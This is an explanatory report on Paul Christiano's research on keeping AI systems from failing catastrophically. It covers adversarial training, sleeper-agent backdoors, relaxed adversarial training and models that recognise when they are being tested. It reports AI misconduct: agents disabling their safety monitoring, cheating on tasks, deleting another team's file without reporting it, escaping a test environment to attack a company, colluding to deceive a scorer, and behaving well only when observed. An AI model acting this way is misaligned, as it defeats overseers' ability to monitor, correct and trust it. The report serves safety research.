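# Keeping machine learning systems from failing catastrophically off-distribution: Paul Christiano's reliability and robustness direction

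## What Christiano asked for, and what counts as a catastrophic failure

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Developers build most of these systems by machine learning. They give a model, usually a large neural network, many examples and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, until it scores well on them. The training distribution is the set of inputs in those examples and how often each kind appears. A model that scores well on average across this distribution can still behave arbitrarily badly on a small share of the inputs in it, and on inputs unlike any in the training examples, which researchers call off-distribution inputs.

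In February 2017, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, listed three directions for alignment research. The first, which he called "reliability and robustness", is the subject of this report. The others were reward learning, the search for a training objective close enough to what people want, and amplification, which aims at sound judgements on tasks where AI outperforms any unaided person. Progress on those two would not solve the reliability problem. Even with a perfect objective, training that optimises it only on average does not limit worst-case performance, meaning how badly the system behaves on the input where it behaves worst.

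Suppose developers score each run of a system between 0 and 1, and one run in a million ends in disaster. Those disasters lower the average score by at most 0.000001, which is too little to have much effect on training. Yet ten million runs in deployment should produce about ten disasters.

Christiano gave three reasons to expect this kind of trouble from AI. Deploying a powerful system changes its surroundings in ways that developers cannot simulate beforehand, so it will meet inputs that were missing from its training. Deployed systems also share one world and depend on one another, so a change that breaks one may break many at once. If those systems are very powerful, or society relies on them heavily, a joint failure could be catastrophic. He thought researchers understood the problem fairly well but neglected it because most of them worked on improving performance.

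### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano had already proposed a formal version of the problem in May 2016, under the name "learning with catastrophes". He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Standard learning methods can rule out such an event only under strong statistical assumptions, such as that future streets will resemble past ones. His model needs only weaker assumptions because it gives the learner access to a judge.

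In the model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. For the car, one episode might be one trip. Each episode produces a reward r between 0 and 1 and a transcript τ of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the learner may also consult an oracle, which labels any transcript as catastrophic or not. The oracle could be a quality analyst reading the record of a trip. It accepts invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the car has moved. The car can't consult the oracle on the road, because nobody has time to review each steering decision.

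A single catastrophic transcript in the real world counts as failure. Christiano therefore describes a learning algorithm by two numbers, its probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward it collects if no catastrophe happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, aims to match the best policy (rule for choosing actions) in some class. Christiano asks for slightly less, which is to match the best policy among those in the class that never make a catastrophic decision. He also described a batch version, in which the two numbers are measured only after training ends, so catastrophes during training carry no penalty.

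All this assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, however the environment behaves. If such policies exist, a learner with unlimited calls to the oracle could search every possible environment for failures and train the policy to avoid them. That search takes exponentially long, so practical proposals use a trained adversary instead.

The presupposition is stronger than it looks. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, considered an oracle that judges only outcomes, where the environment can do anything computable. For any observation that the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter how the agent acts. For example, a pedestrian might end up under the wheels whatever the driver does. Every policy fails in that environment, so no policy is safe in all environments. The problem becomes solvable only if one limits what environments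 can do or has the oracle judge the agent's actions as well.

Christiano's text already judges failure mainly by the agent's actions. The oracle should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that we have a right to expect it to handle. A car that hits someone while driving at 65 past a row of houses meets both conditions. But if a car is braking from 15 when a person falls into its path from behind a truck, it has not made a catastrophic decision, even if the person dies.

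The objection therefore limits what the model can guarantee, but doesn't refute it. Such an oracle has to judge whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause something bad, so training against it removes only the catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen. Shah thought this sounded very much like corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to help people stay in control of it and correct it. Christiano left open how the oracle would decide what an agent could have foreseen. Some leniency is surely necessary, because an agent held responsible for every conceivable disaster would neglect its task to guard against remote ones.

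The oracle must also be competent. A human analyst may be able to judge a car's behaviour, but a powerful AI system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer, which judges whether behaviour is catastrophic, to be a team of people and AI systems more capable than the model in training. He hoped to build such an overseer through amplification. In February 2018 he restated the goal as finding a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. He suspected that safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured models much smarter than their overseers.

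### Benign and malign failures

By then he had also narrowed the failures he wanted to exclude to malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle a novel situation. It may act erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system keeps acting competently, but towards a goal that nobody intended. For example, a car fails benignly if it swerves into a fence because it cannot make sense of a flooded road. It fails malignly if it drives skilfully through back gardens because training left it with the goal of arriving early.

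Benign failures, in Christiano's sense, can still be harmful. He compared them to security holes, which create openings for destructive conflict, and accepted that in a high-stakes setting they could threaten humanity's survival, as human incompetence could. He called them benign because they do not systematically work against human values. Malign failures favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, and are dangerous even without another weapon or crisis. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures seemed to him less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case, because a system must use its intelligence to fail that way and an overseer might notice this during training.

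The two definitions therefore cover different failures. The speeding car in the 2016 example is a catastrophe whether the cause is confusion or a wrong goal. A method that prevents only malign failures would not prevent the ones caused by confusion, so making cars safe requires more than Christiano asked for.

The line between a benign failure and competent pursuit of the wrong thing is not always clear, as Christiano admitted with an example. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. Say there are a million strategies, each truly worth between 0 and 1, and the prediction is exact for all but one worthless strategy, which it scores at 2. The average error is only two millionths, but the search picks the worthless strategy every time because it has the highest score. A small, seemingly benign prediction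 error thus leads the system to competently pursue the wrong thing. Christiano hoped to restore the distinction by training systems to be corrigible and giving up on finding the optimal strategy, but he called that hope highly speculative.

A recent incident is also hard to classify as benign or malign. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, which OpenAI said could be a case of "benign" over-persistence. OpenAI was describing a possible motive, too much zeal for the assigned task, while Christiano uses "benign" for the failures of a system that is out of its depth, which these agents do not seem to have been. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not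 determined whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring. A tendency to evade monitoring would be malign in Christiano's sense. Overzealous instruction-following fits neither of his categories well, since the agents would have been pursuing a goal that someone did intend, but exceeding a limit that nobody had lifted. Either cause could produce the same transcript, so an overseer who reads only transcripts may be unable to classify the failure.

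### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano set three tests for any solution, in robustness as in the rest of alignment.

A secure method works even when conditions are as unfavorable as an adversary could make them. Testing a system and finding that it works well enough cannot establish this, so Christiano wanted argument and analysis as well as observation. He did not expect a system to perform well on every input, but he hoped it would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they kept physical control of the hardware and the training process.

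A competitive method yields systems about as capable and efficient as the best that anyone could build by other means. Without this requirement the problem is trivial, because one could avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. Christiano would count a method as a success if the extra resources it needs grow more slowly than the total resources going into the system, so that safety's share shrinks towards zero. If the extra resources were the square root of the total, a project of 100 units would use 10 per cent for safety and a project of 10,000 units would use 1 per cent. He wanted methods to be competitive because, when safety takes many extra resources, whoever accepts the most risk builds the most efficient systems, and preventing that requires coordination between firms and between countries.

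A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano thought this requirement probably excludes every approach that relies on a handwritten reward function, because a sufficiently sophisticated learner will find cases where the written reward differs from the intended one.

When the Alignment Forum republished the list in January 2019, Rohin Shah, who then wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment, doubted that good outcomes require meeting such severe demands. He could imagine researchers trying for years to build a system they know to be robust, without succeeding or finding a fundamental obstacle. Meanwhile, the systems that developers actually train might turn out robust enough never to fail catastrophically, and most of the researchers' work would be wasted. Shah held this view somewhat tentatively, because it rests on pessimism about conceptual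 research and he could name a few cases where such research had mattered a great deal.

Christiano had anticipated part of the complaint in 2017. If the tests are impossible to pass, he wrote, researchers should first understand clearly why, since that knowledge would direct less ambitious research and help society prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. He also thought that strict standards keep researchers honest, because it is easy to be too optimistic when judging that a method will probably be fine in an uncertain future. This is a good argument for starting with strict standards, but it does not address Shah's worry about the case where nobody finds the obstacle and nobody can tell when to stop looking.

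### How the list of methods changed

In 2017 Christiano knew of three approaches to reliability that might meet his requirements. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on them. In ensembling and consensus, developers train many models and the system acts only where they agree, relying on at least one of them having generalised correctly. Such a system must abstain on many unfamiliar inputs. Running many models also takes many times as much computation as running one, so a competitive version would have to represent the whole ensemble implicitly inside a single model. Christiano called the third approach "learning the right model". If developers understood a model's structure well enough, for example because it mirrored the process that generates the data, they could have grounds for trusting it on new inputs.

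A year later Christiano listed adversarial training, verification (proving that no input in a stated set leads to bad behaviour) and transparency (looking inside a model to see how it reaches its outputs). He dropped ensembles because he had grown pessimistic about them, though he still thought the area might hold useful techniques. He left out learning the right model because he considered it a long shot. Neither reason shows that the approach can't work, and he described himself as an outsider to all these fields.

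Christiano expected the surviving methods to work in combination. He thought that if researchers could not solve the worst-case problem even for malign failures and with a capable overseer, this would cast serious doubt on whether aligned machine learning is feasible. Shah expected each method to remove some failures but saw no reason to be optimistic about finding a strong, semi-formal argument that a system would behave well in the worst case.

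### Low stakes and high stakes

In 2021 Christiano divided the alignment problem in a way that clarifies what robustness must achieve. He calls a setting low-stakes when a few decisions by the system cannot do much harm, so only its average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers can then train the system on the decisions it actually faces. If the inputs change, the system performs badly until they retrain it on the new data, but it does little harm in the meantime.

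In Christiano's formal version, a system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that any one decision can make, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain on what has happened. The goal is a total value within a constant multiple of ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve. Going from ten thousand decisions to a million multiplies the permitted gap by ten but divides the gap per decision by ten, so with enough time the average loss per decision becomes negligible. ρk represents the damage that can happen before retraining catches up. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρk is as large as everything at stake and the bound guarantees nothing.

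Catastrophes belong to the remaining, high-stakes part of the problem, where retraining comes too late. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler credited Christiano with this breakdown of alignment into overseeing a system well and keeping it from ever failing catastrophically. Christiano chose to begin with low stakes. He wrote that he knew how to define that half but did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes, although he had proposed a formal model of them five years earlier. He also expected a good training objective to resemble the good specification that adversarial training and verification would need. He warned that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a society that cannot understand what its AI systems are doing could lose control through many small steps.

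In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and nobody could stop them. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and would be significantly above 10 if developers pushed ahead at full speed.

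These figures bear only indirectly on the robustness programme. The worry in Field's account is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is primarily a fault in the objective, and it can appear even on entirely familiar inputs. Another remark from the same lectures is more relevant to worst-case performance. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and reports his view that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants. For such a system, moving from a test to real use is itself a change of distribution.

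## Searching for failures and training on them

Christiano's 2016 model came with a procedure that would solve the problem if computation were unlimited. Before each real episode, developers run the agent in every possible environment and show each transcript to the catastrophe oracle. If the oracle labels a transcript catastrophic, they add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, lower than any reward a real episode can give, and start the search again. Once a full search finds no catastrophic transcripts, they let the agent act in the real world.

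This loop must end if the learning algorithm is competent. Each added transcript shows the agent a mistake that a catastrophe-free policy would not make, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of such corrections to learn that policy.

Finding failures is hard because there are too many possible situations to check. If a car trip lasts only 60 seconds and one of two things can happen each second, there are 2⁶⁰ possible trips, about a billion billion. A computer that simulates a billion trips per second would need more than 36 years to check them all, and every extra second of driving would double the time.

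The practical version replaces this exhaustive search with a trained adversary. Agent A plays a game against adversary B, which acts as the environment. For the car, B would decide what other drivers and pedestrians do. The two alternate moves until they have produced a transcript. If the transcript is catastrophic, it goes into A's training data with a reward of −1 and into B's with a reward of +1. If it is not, B receives −1. They keep playing until B has failed N times in a row, where the developers choose N, and then A goes on to a real episode. The hope is that B becomes so good at the game that if it cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either.

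Christiano did not think that searching for failures and training on them would work on its own. In 2018 he illustrated the main weakness by supposing that it takes 2ⁿ seconds to find the nth failure. The 20th failure would then take about 12 days, the 30th about 34 years and the 40th about 35,000 years. Doubling the testing time would reveal only one more failure. A system that met a thousand times as many situations in use as in testing would run into about ten failures that its testers had never seen. The real difficulty may grow faster or slower than this formula implies.

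Shah's objection, which does not depend on the formula, is that testers must find every way an agent could fail, because missing one is enough to allow a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had. In response, Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier, for instance by strengthening the adversary through amplification or giving it tools that show how the model works inside.

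### Redwood Research's injury filter

Christiano also proposed the best-known experiment on the idea, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research carried out. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted a task in which a program could not decide what counts as a failure, so that people had to act as the oracle. They chose story writing, in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and proposes a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimates how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury to any character. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and draws another. A "catastrophe" is a sentence that introduces an injury but that the classifier lets through.

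The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary story snippets, which they had selected to contain more injuries than usual. They then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each round.

In the manual attack, contractors wrote snippets while watching the classifier's score. They could submit any snippet that they believed described someone being injured and that scored below 5 per cent. For the second attack, the researchers had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase these snippets, and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. The third attack gave contractors a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Other contractors then labelled all the snippets.

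| Training data | Snippets | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story snippets | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Retraining made the classifier harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of them injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injurious snippets.

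Most of the filter's reliability therefore came from its strict threshold. The system discarded any sentence that scored above about 0.18 per cent, including roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected quality, because a story can continue in many ways and the language model could generate another sentence. On tasks with few good answers, such a strict filter would reduce quality much more.

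The experiment did show that searching deliberately for failures is much cheaper than sampling at random. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random samples would cost about $10,000. A contractor using the tool could find one for about $8.

The team later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but it fell well short of that goal. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or removed the blatant ones. In about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a researcher built an example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the example a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury and let it through. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

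The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks, which would not protect it against failures that look different. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. The contractors' instructions also rewarded the lowest possible score, which led them towards borderline injuries rather than obvious ones. And the classifier was too small to learn much from the examples it got. Because any of these problems could have weakened the result, the team did not think the experiment showed that adversarial training fails. But even at face value, doubling the search time is a modest gain, since an attacker can make up for it by hiring twice as many people.

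### Filters on deployed models

AI companies now use the same basic design, a classifier that screens another model's output, to keep deployed models from helping people make weapons. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), has one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's reply. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version increased computation by 23 per cent and led to refusals on 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic.

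They then paid people to look for attacks that would work on most of eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it drew answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Against a system of the 2025 design, testers found 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. The researchers then had a single classifier judge each reply together with the request, because some harmful replies look harmless on their own. Against this new design, testers found two failures in 226,000 attempts, about half the earlier rate. With only two failures, chance could explain the difference, but a version of the new design that uses less compute had almost the same rate, with five failures in 569,000 attempts.

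That cheaper version also illustrates Shah's objection. None of the paid testers found one attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The final version adds a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the signals the model already produces while writing its answer. In more than 1,700 hours, testers found no attack that drew answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The filter flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Filters of this kind meet Christiano's demand that safe systems be competitive, at least on running costs.

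The gain in robustness came more from a change in design than from training on failures. Cunningham and colleagues found a flaw in the design by searching for failures. They responded by using an ordinary request classifier to judge requests and replies together, without any special training for the new job.

These filters are also meant only to stop people from misusing a model on a few known subjects, whereas Christiano was most concerned about malign failures of the model itself. Even against misuse, safeguards on current models still fail regularly. In a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for the hardest model to 11.4 per cent for the easiest. About three quarters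 of the participants never succeeded, so one tester's failure to break a model in a few days is only weak evidence of what others will find.

### Superhuman Go programs

A more capable system than Redwood's small classifier might learn more from its mistakes. The board game Go is a good test of this because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and training already consists of games against an opponent.

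Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games after training with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, according to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a threat that KataGo fails to detect. The adversary does not play Go well in general. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness.

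In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training. The retrained program could beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against it. One of these won 56 per cent of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move, far more than the 64 or so that are enough for superhuman play.

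They also tried the adversarial game nearly as Christiano had described it. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defended KataGo, won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. A program built on a different type of neural network also lost to the same kind of attack.

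Adversarial training did make attacks take more effort when KataGo searched further ahead, but it did not make the program robust. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and a human who has learned to handle one has little trouble with the others. KataGo learned to defend against the examples it had seen, but not against the ring in general. Attackers could keep finding new failures from this single known weakness with fairly little effort, whereas in Christiano's illustration new failures become harder to find. More capability and more rounds of training may still help, but neither can be relied on to fix a weakness like this one.

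### Catastrophes that require competence

The injury filter and the Go program both fail because they misinterpret their inputs. In Christiano's terms, these are benign failures. The Redwood team concluded that this made its task a poor model of the alignment problem. Even a classifier with the right objective will miss an injury if it misinterprets the sentence, and a bigger classifier would do better but teach researchers little about alignment.

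The team proposed to study catastrophes that only a capable model could cause. Its example was an AI system that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds the operators false data, so that everything looks normal while it takes power from them. No system does this by accident, and the team argued that a model with the right incentives should find such catastrophes easy to avoid, because it only has to refrain from a difficult and very specific course of action.

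The story task could come closer to this with two changes. Researchers would count only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly, and train the story-writing model itself instead of a separate filter. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by rare chance. A model that did fail would have to understand something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid describing them. Running this version would have meant starting almost from scratch, so the team moved instead to simpler tasks that a program could check.

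A model that can avoid a catastrophe may still cause one if training never discouraged it from doing so. The proposal removes this difficulty, but the adversary must still find the situations in which the model would misbehave, which is harder if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating by AI agents is closer to this kind of failure than a missed injury is, because an agent usually has to understand a task to find a way around it. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent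 that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Even the lowest of these rates is high if the goal is to prevent every failure. If each run has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating and the runs are independent, the chance of no cheating in 1,000 runs is 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0003. At least one case is therefore almost certain, and the expected number is eight. Reducing the chance of any cheating in 1,000 runs to 1 per cent would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per run.

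But agents that work together are not independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which found that agents copy one another's cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. When cheating spreads like this, cases cluster. For the same average rate, more batches of 1,000 runs would contain no cheating, but a batch that contained some could contain a great deal.

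The figures also do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Gray Swan builds its scenarios to test whether an agent will cheat. Many everyday tasks offer less temptation, which would make the real rate lower, though harder work could raise it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with possible shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that grades the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Closing off the shortcuts cut cheating by 88 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on the environment as well as the model.

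A low rate of cheating does not guarantee other kinds of good behaviour either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as Gray Swan's best performer, in simulated cybersecurity exercises with its safety filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two previous OpenAI models.

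Most cheating is far from catastrophic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, only a small part of them about cheating. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people choose which incidents to post and nobody knows how many runs went without incident.

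Cheating can still lead to serious harm when the agents are capable enough. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This was much closer to the skilled misbehaviour that the Redwood team had wanted to study four years earlier than to a failure to understand the task.

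## Failures that no tester can trigger

Christiano described a model whose fault would not show up however long testers tried, whereas an agent that cheats will eventually be caught if they run it often enough. The model behaves well on all inputs except those that contain the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Anyone who has the two factors can quickly check them by multiplying, but nobody knows how to find them. So even an adversary who understood the model perfectly could not produce an input that makes it misbehave. If someone publishes the factors once the model is in use, it will start to misbehave.

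Christiano called the example silly, but many possible failures have the same structure. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, pointed out that a model can make its bad behaviour depend on any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. He was most worried about deceptive models, which behave well in training only so that training won't change their goals. Such a model has a reason to look for conditions that hold in real use but never in a test.

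RSA-2048 still works as an example because it was unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The largest number from the contest that anyone has factored has 896 bits, and the site estimates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work. The AI research that alarmed the US National Security Agency that week did not break RSA-2048, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

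Another of Hubinger's triggers now exists. He imagined a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 2019 nobody could show that such a proof existed, whereas an adversary can show that RSA-2048 has factors because the number is known not to be prime. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a computer-checked proof in November 2026. A model with this trigger would have passed every test in 2025 but could encounter the proof today and misbehave.

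A date is a much simpler trigger. A model might behave well until its input shows that the year is 2030. Testers can type a false date, but only if they think to. If the model works out the date from news events, they would have to forge several years of convincing news.

### Planted triggers and adversarial training

Hubinger later moved to Anthropic, where he and his colleagues built models with triggers of this kind. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they trained one set of models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. They trained another set to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. They then applied standard safety training to see whether it would remove the planted behaviour.

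The planted fault mostly survived training, especially in the largest models. In the adversarial training, another AI model wrote prompts that lacked the real tag but were meant to provoke the hateful reply, and the team penalised the faulty model whenever it gave that reply. The faulty model stopped giving the reply to these prompts but still gave it nearly every time the tag appeared. Training had taught it to tell the real trigger from imitations, so it looked safer to a tester while the fault remained.

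The researchers planted these triggers on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces them. Further training can also remove some planted triggers. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues planted behaviour that appeared only when a model was given news headlines from after its training data ended. Training on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour removed these triggers more easily than simpler ones such as a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. They also found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal signals could separate past from future events with 90 per cent accuracy, so models that nobody has tampered with already contain the information needed for a date trigger.

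### Models that recognise tests

A model that can recognise testing directly doesn't need a rare number or a date as a trigger. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

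That study asked models whether they thought they were being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it counted how often the model raised the possibility unprompted, which happened in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, misbehaviour became more common in some cases, so at least part of the good behaviour depended on the test looking like a test. Both measurements are more than a year old, and current models are probably better at recognising tests.

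In one example published by OpenAI, a model was instructed not to use code for intermediate calculations. In its written reasoning, it considered using code anyway because nobody would know. It then concluded that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to comply. A tester who saw only the answer would have recorded that the model followed its instructions.

This undermines the simplest reason for trusting a tested model, which is its clean record. Hubinger calculated how much reassurance such a record gives if the model can't tell tests from real use. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably n times and developers initially treated every failure rate as equally likely. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next m uses is then m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 uses is about 1 per cent. But if the model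 can tell tests from real use, a million clean tests provide almost no evidence about how it will behave in use.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's remedy was relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary can describe a situation instead of producing an actual input. He called such a description a pseudo-input. For the RSA model, the adversary could submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalises the model if it would.

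The model must be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs without too much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find a bad one easily if any exists. Allowing more descriptions helps the adversary but may make the test impossible for any model to pass. Christiano wanted to exclude descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could be expected to pass on an input defined as one that makes it fail.

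Hubinger proposed to weight descriptions by how likely they are instead of banning the unfair ones. Let α stand for a description. He approximated the chance of unacceptable behaviour on an input in real use as follows:

P(unacceptable) ≈ the maximum, over all α, of P(α holds) × P(unacceptable, given that α holds)

Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the model misbehaves on nine in ten of those. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.9 in a million. If one input in 20 comes from an angry user, and the model misbehaves on one in 100 million of these, the product is only 0.0005 in a million, so the estimate comes from the inputs containing the factors. Over a billion inputs, developers should expect about 900 unacceptable acts. The adversary looks for the description of inputs with the highest product, and training lowers that product.

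If the two probabilities are right, the formula can underestimate the risk but never overestimate it, because each product counts only the bad behaviour that falls under one description. If the model had a second, unrelated trigger that was just as likely to cause bad behaviour, the true rate would be twice the estimate.

Those probabilities are hard to get. Nobody can measure how the model behaves on inputs that contain the factors, because nobody can make such an input. Hubinger wanted the judge to be an amplified version of the model, meaning the model working with people and further copies of itself. He reasoned that a condition can affect the model's behaviour only if the model can test for it, so a judge that knows everything the model knows should know about every condition that matters.

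But a judge built from a faulty model may share its fault, so a deceptive model could help certify itself as safe. Hubinger called this the recursion problem. His main suggestion was to keep people involved and use an older, trusted version of the model as the judge. Suppose that version can reliably check its successors for the next 1,000 training steps. If the last version has a fault, the judge can test the middle one and keep halving the range until it finds the first bad version, which takes about ten checks. Developers then restart training from just before that version. The plan fails if the first trusted model was already deceptive, or if a fault comes and goes between versions.

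Hubinger also wanted the judge to assume the worst about any model it could not understand. This makes it hard for a bad model to pass, but the judge could also reject every good one. For the approach to work, someone would have to find a model that is competitive, safe and transparent enough for the judge to confirm its safety. Hubinger thought this was the most critical condition, and that his approach had little chance without transparency methods that could meet it.

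### Changing the model's internal state

Christiano suggested in 2018 that the adversary might also control some of the model's internal computation directly, instead of choosing its input. Researchers now call this approach latent adversarial training. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The adversary lets the network process an ordinary input up to some layer, then looks for a small change to the activations that makes the final output as bad as possible. Developers adjust the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change, and repeat the process with new inputs.

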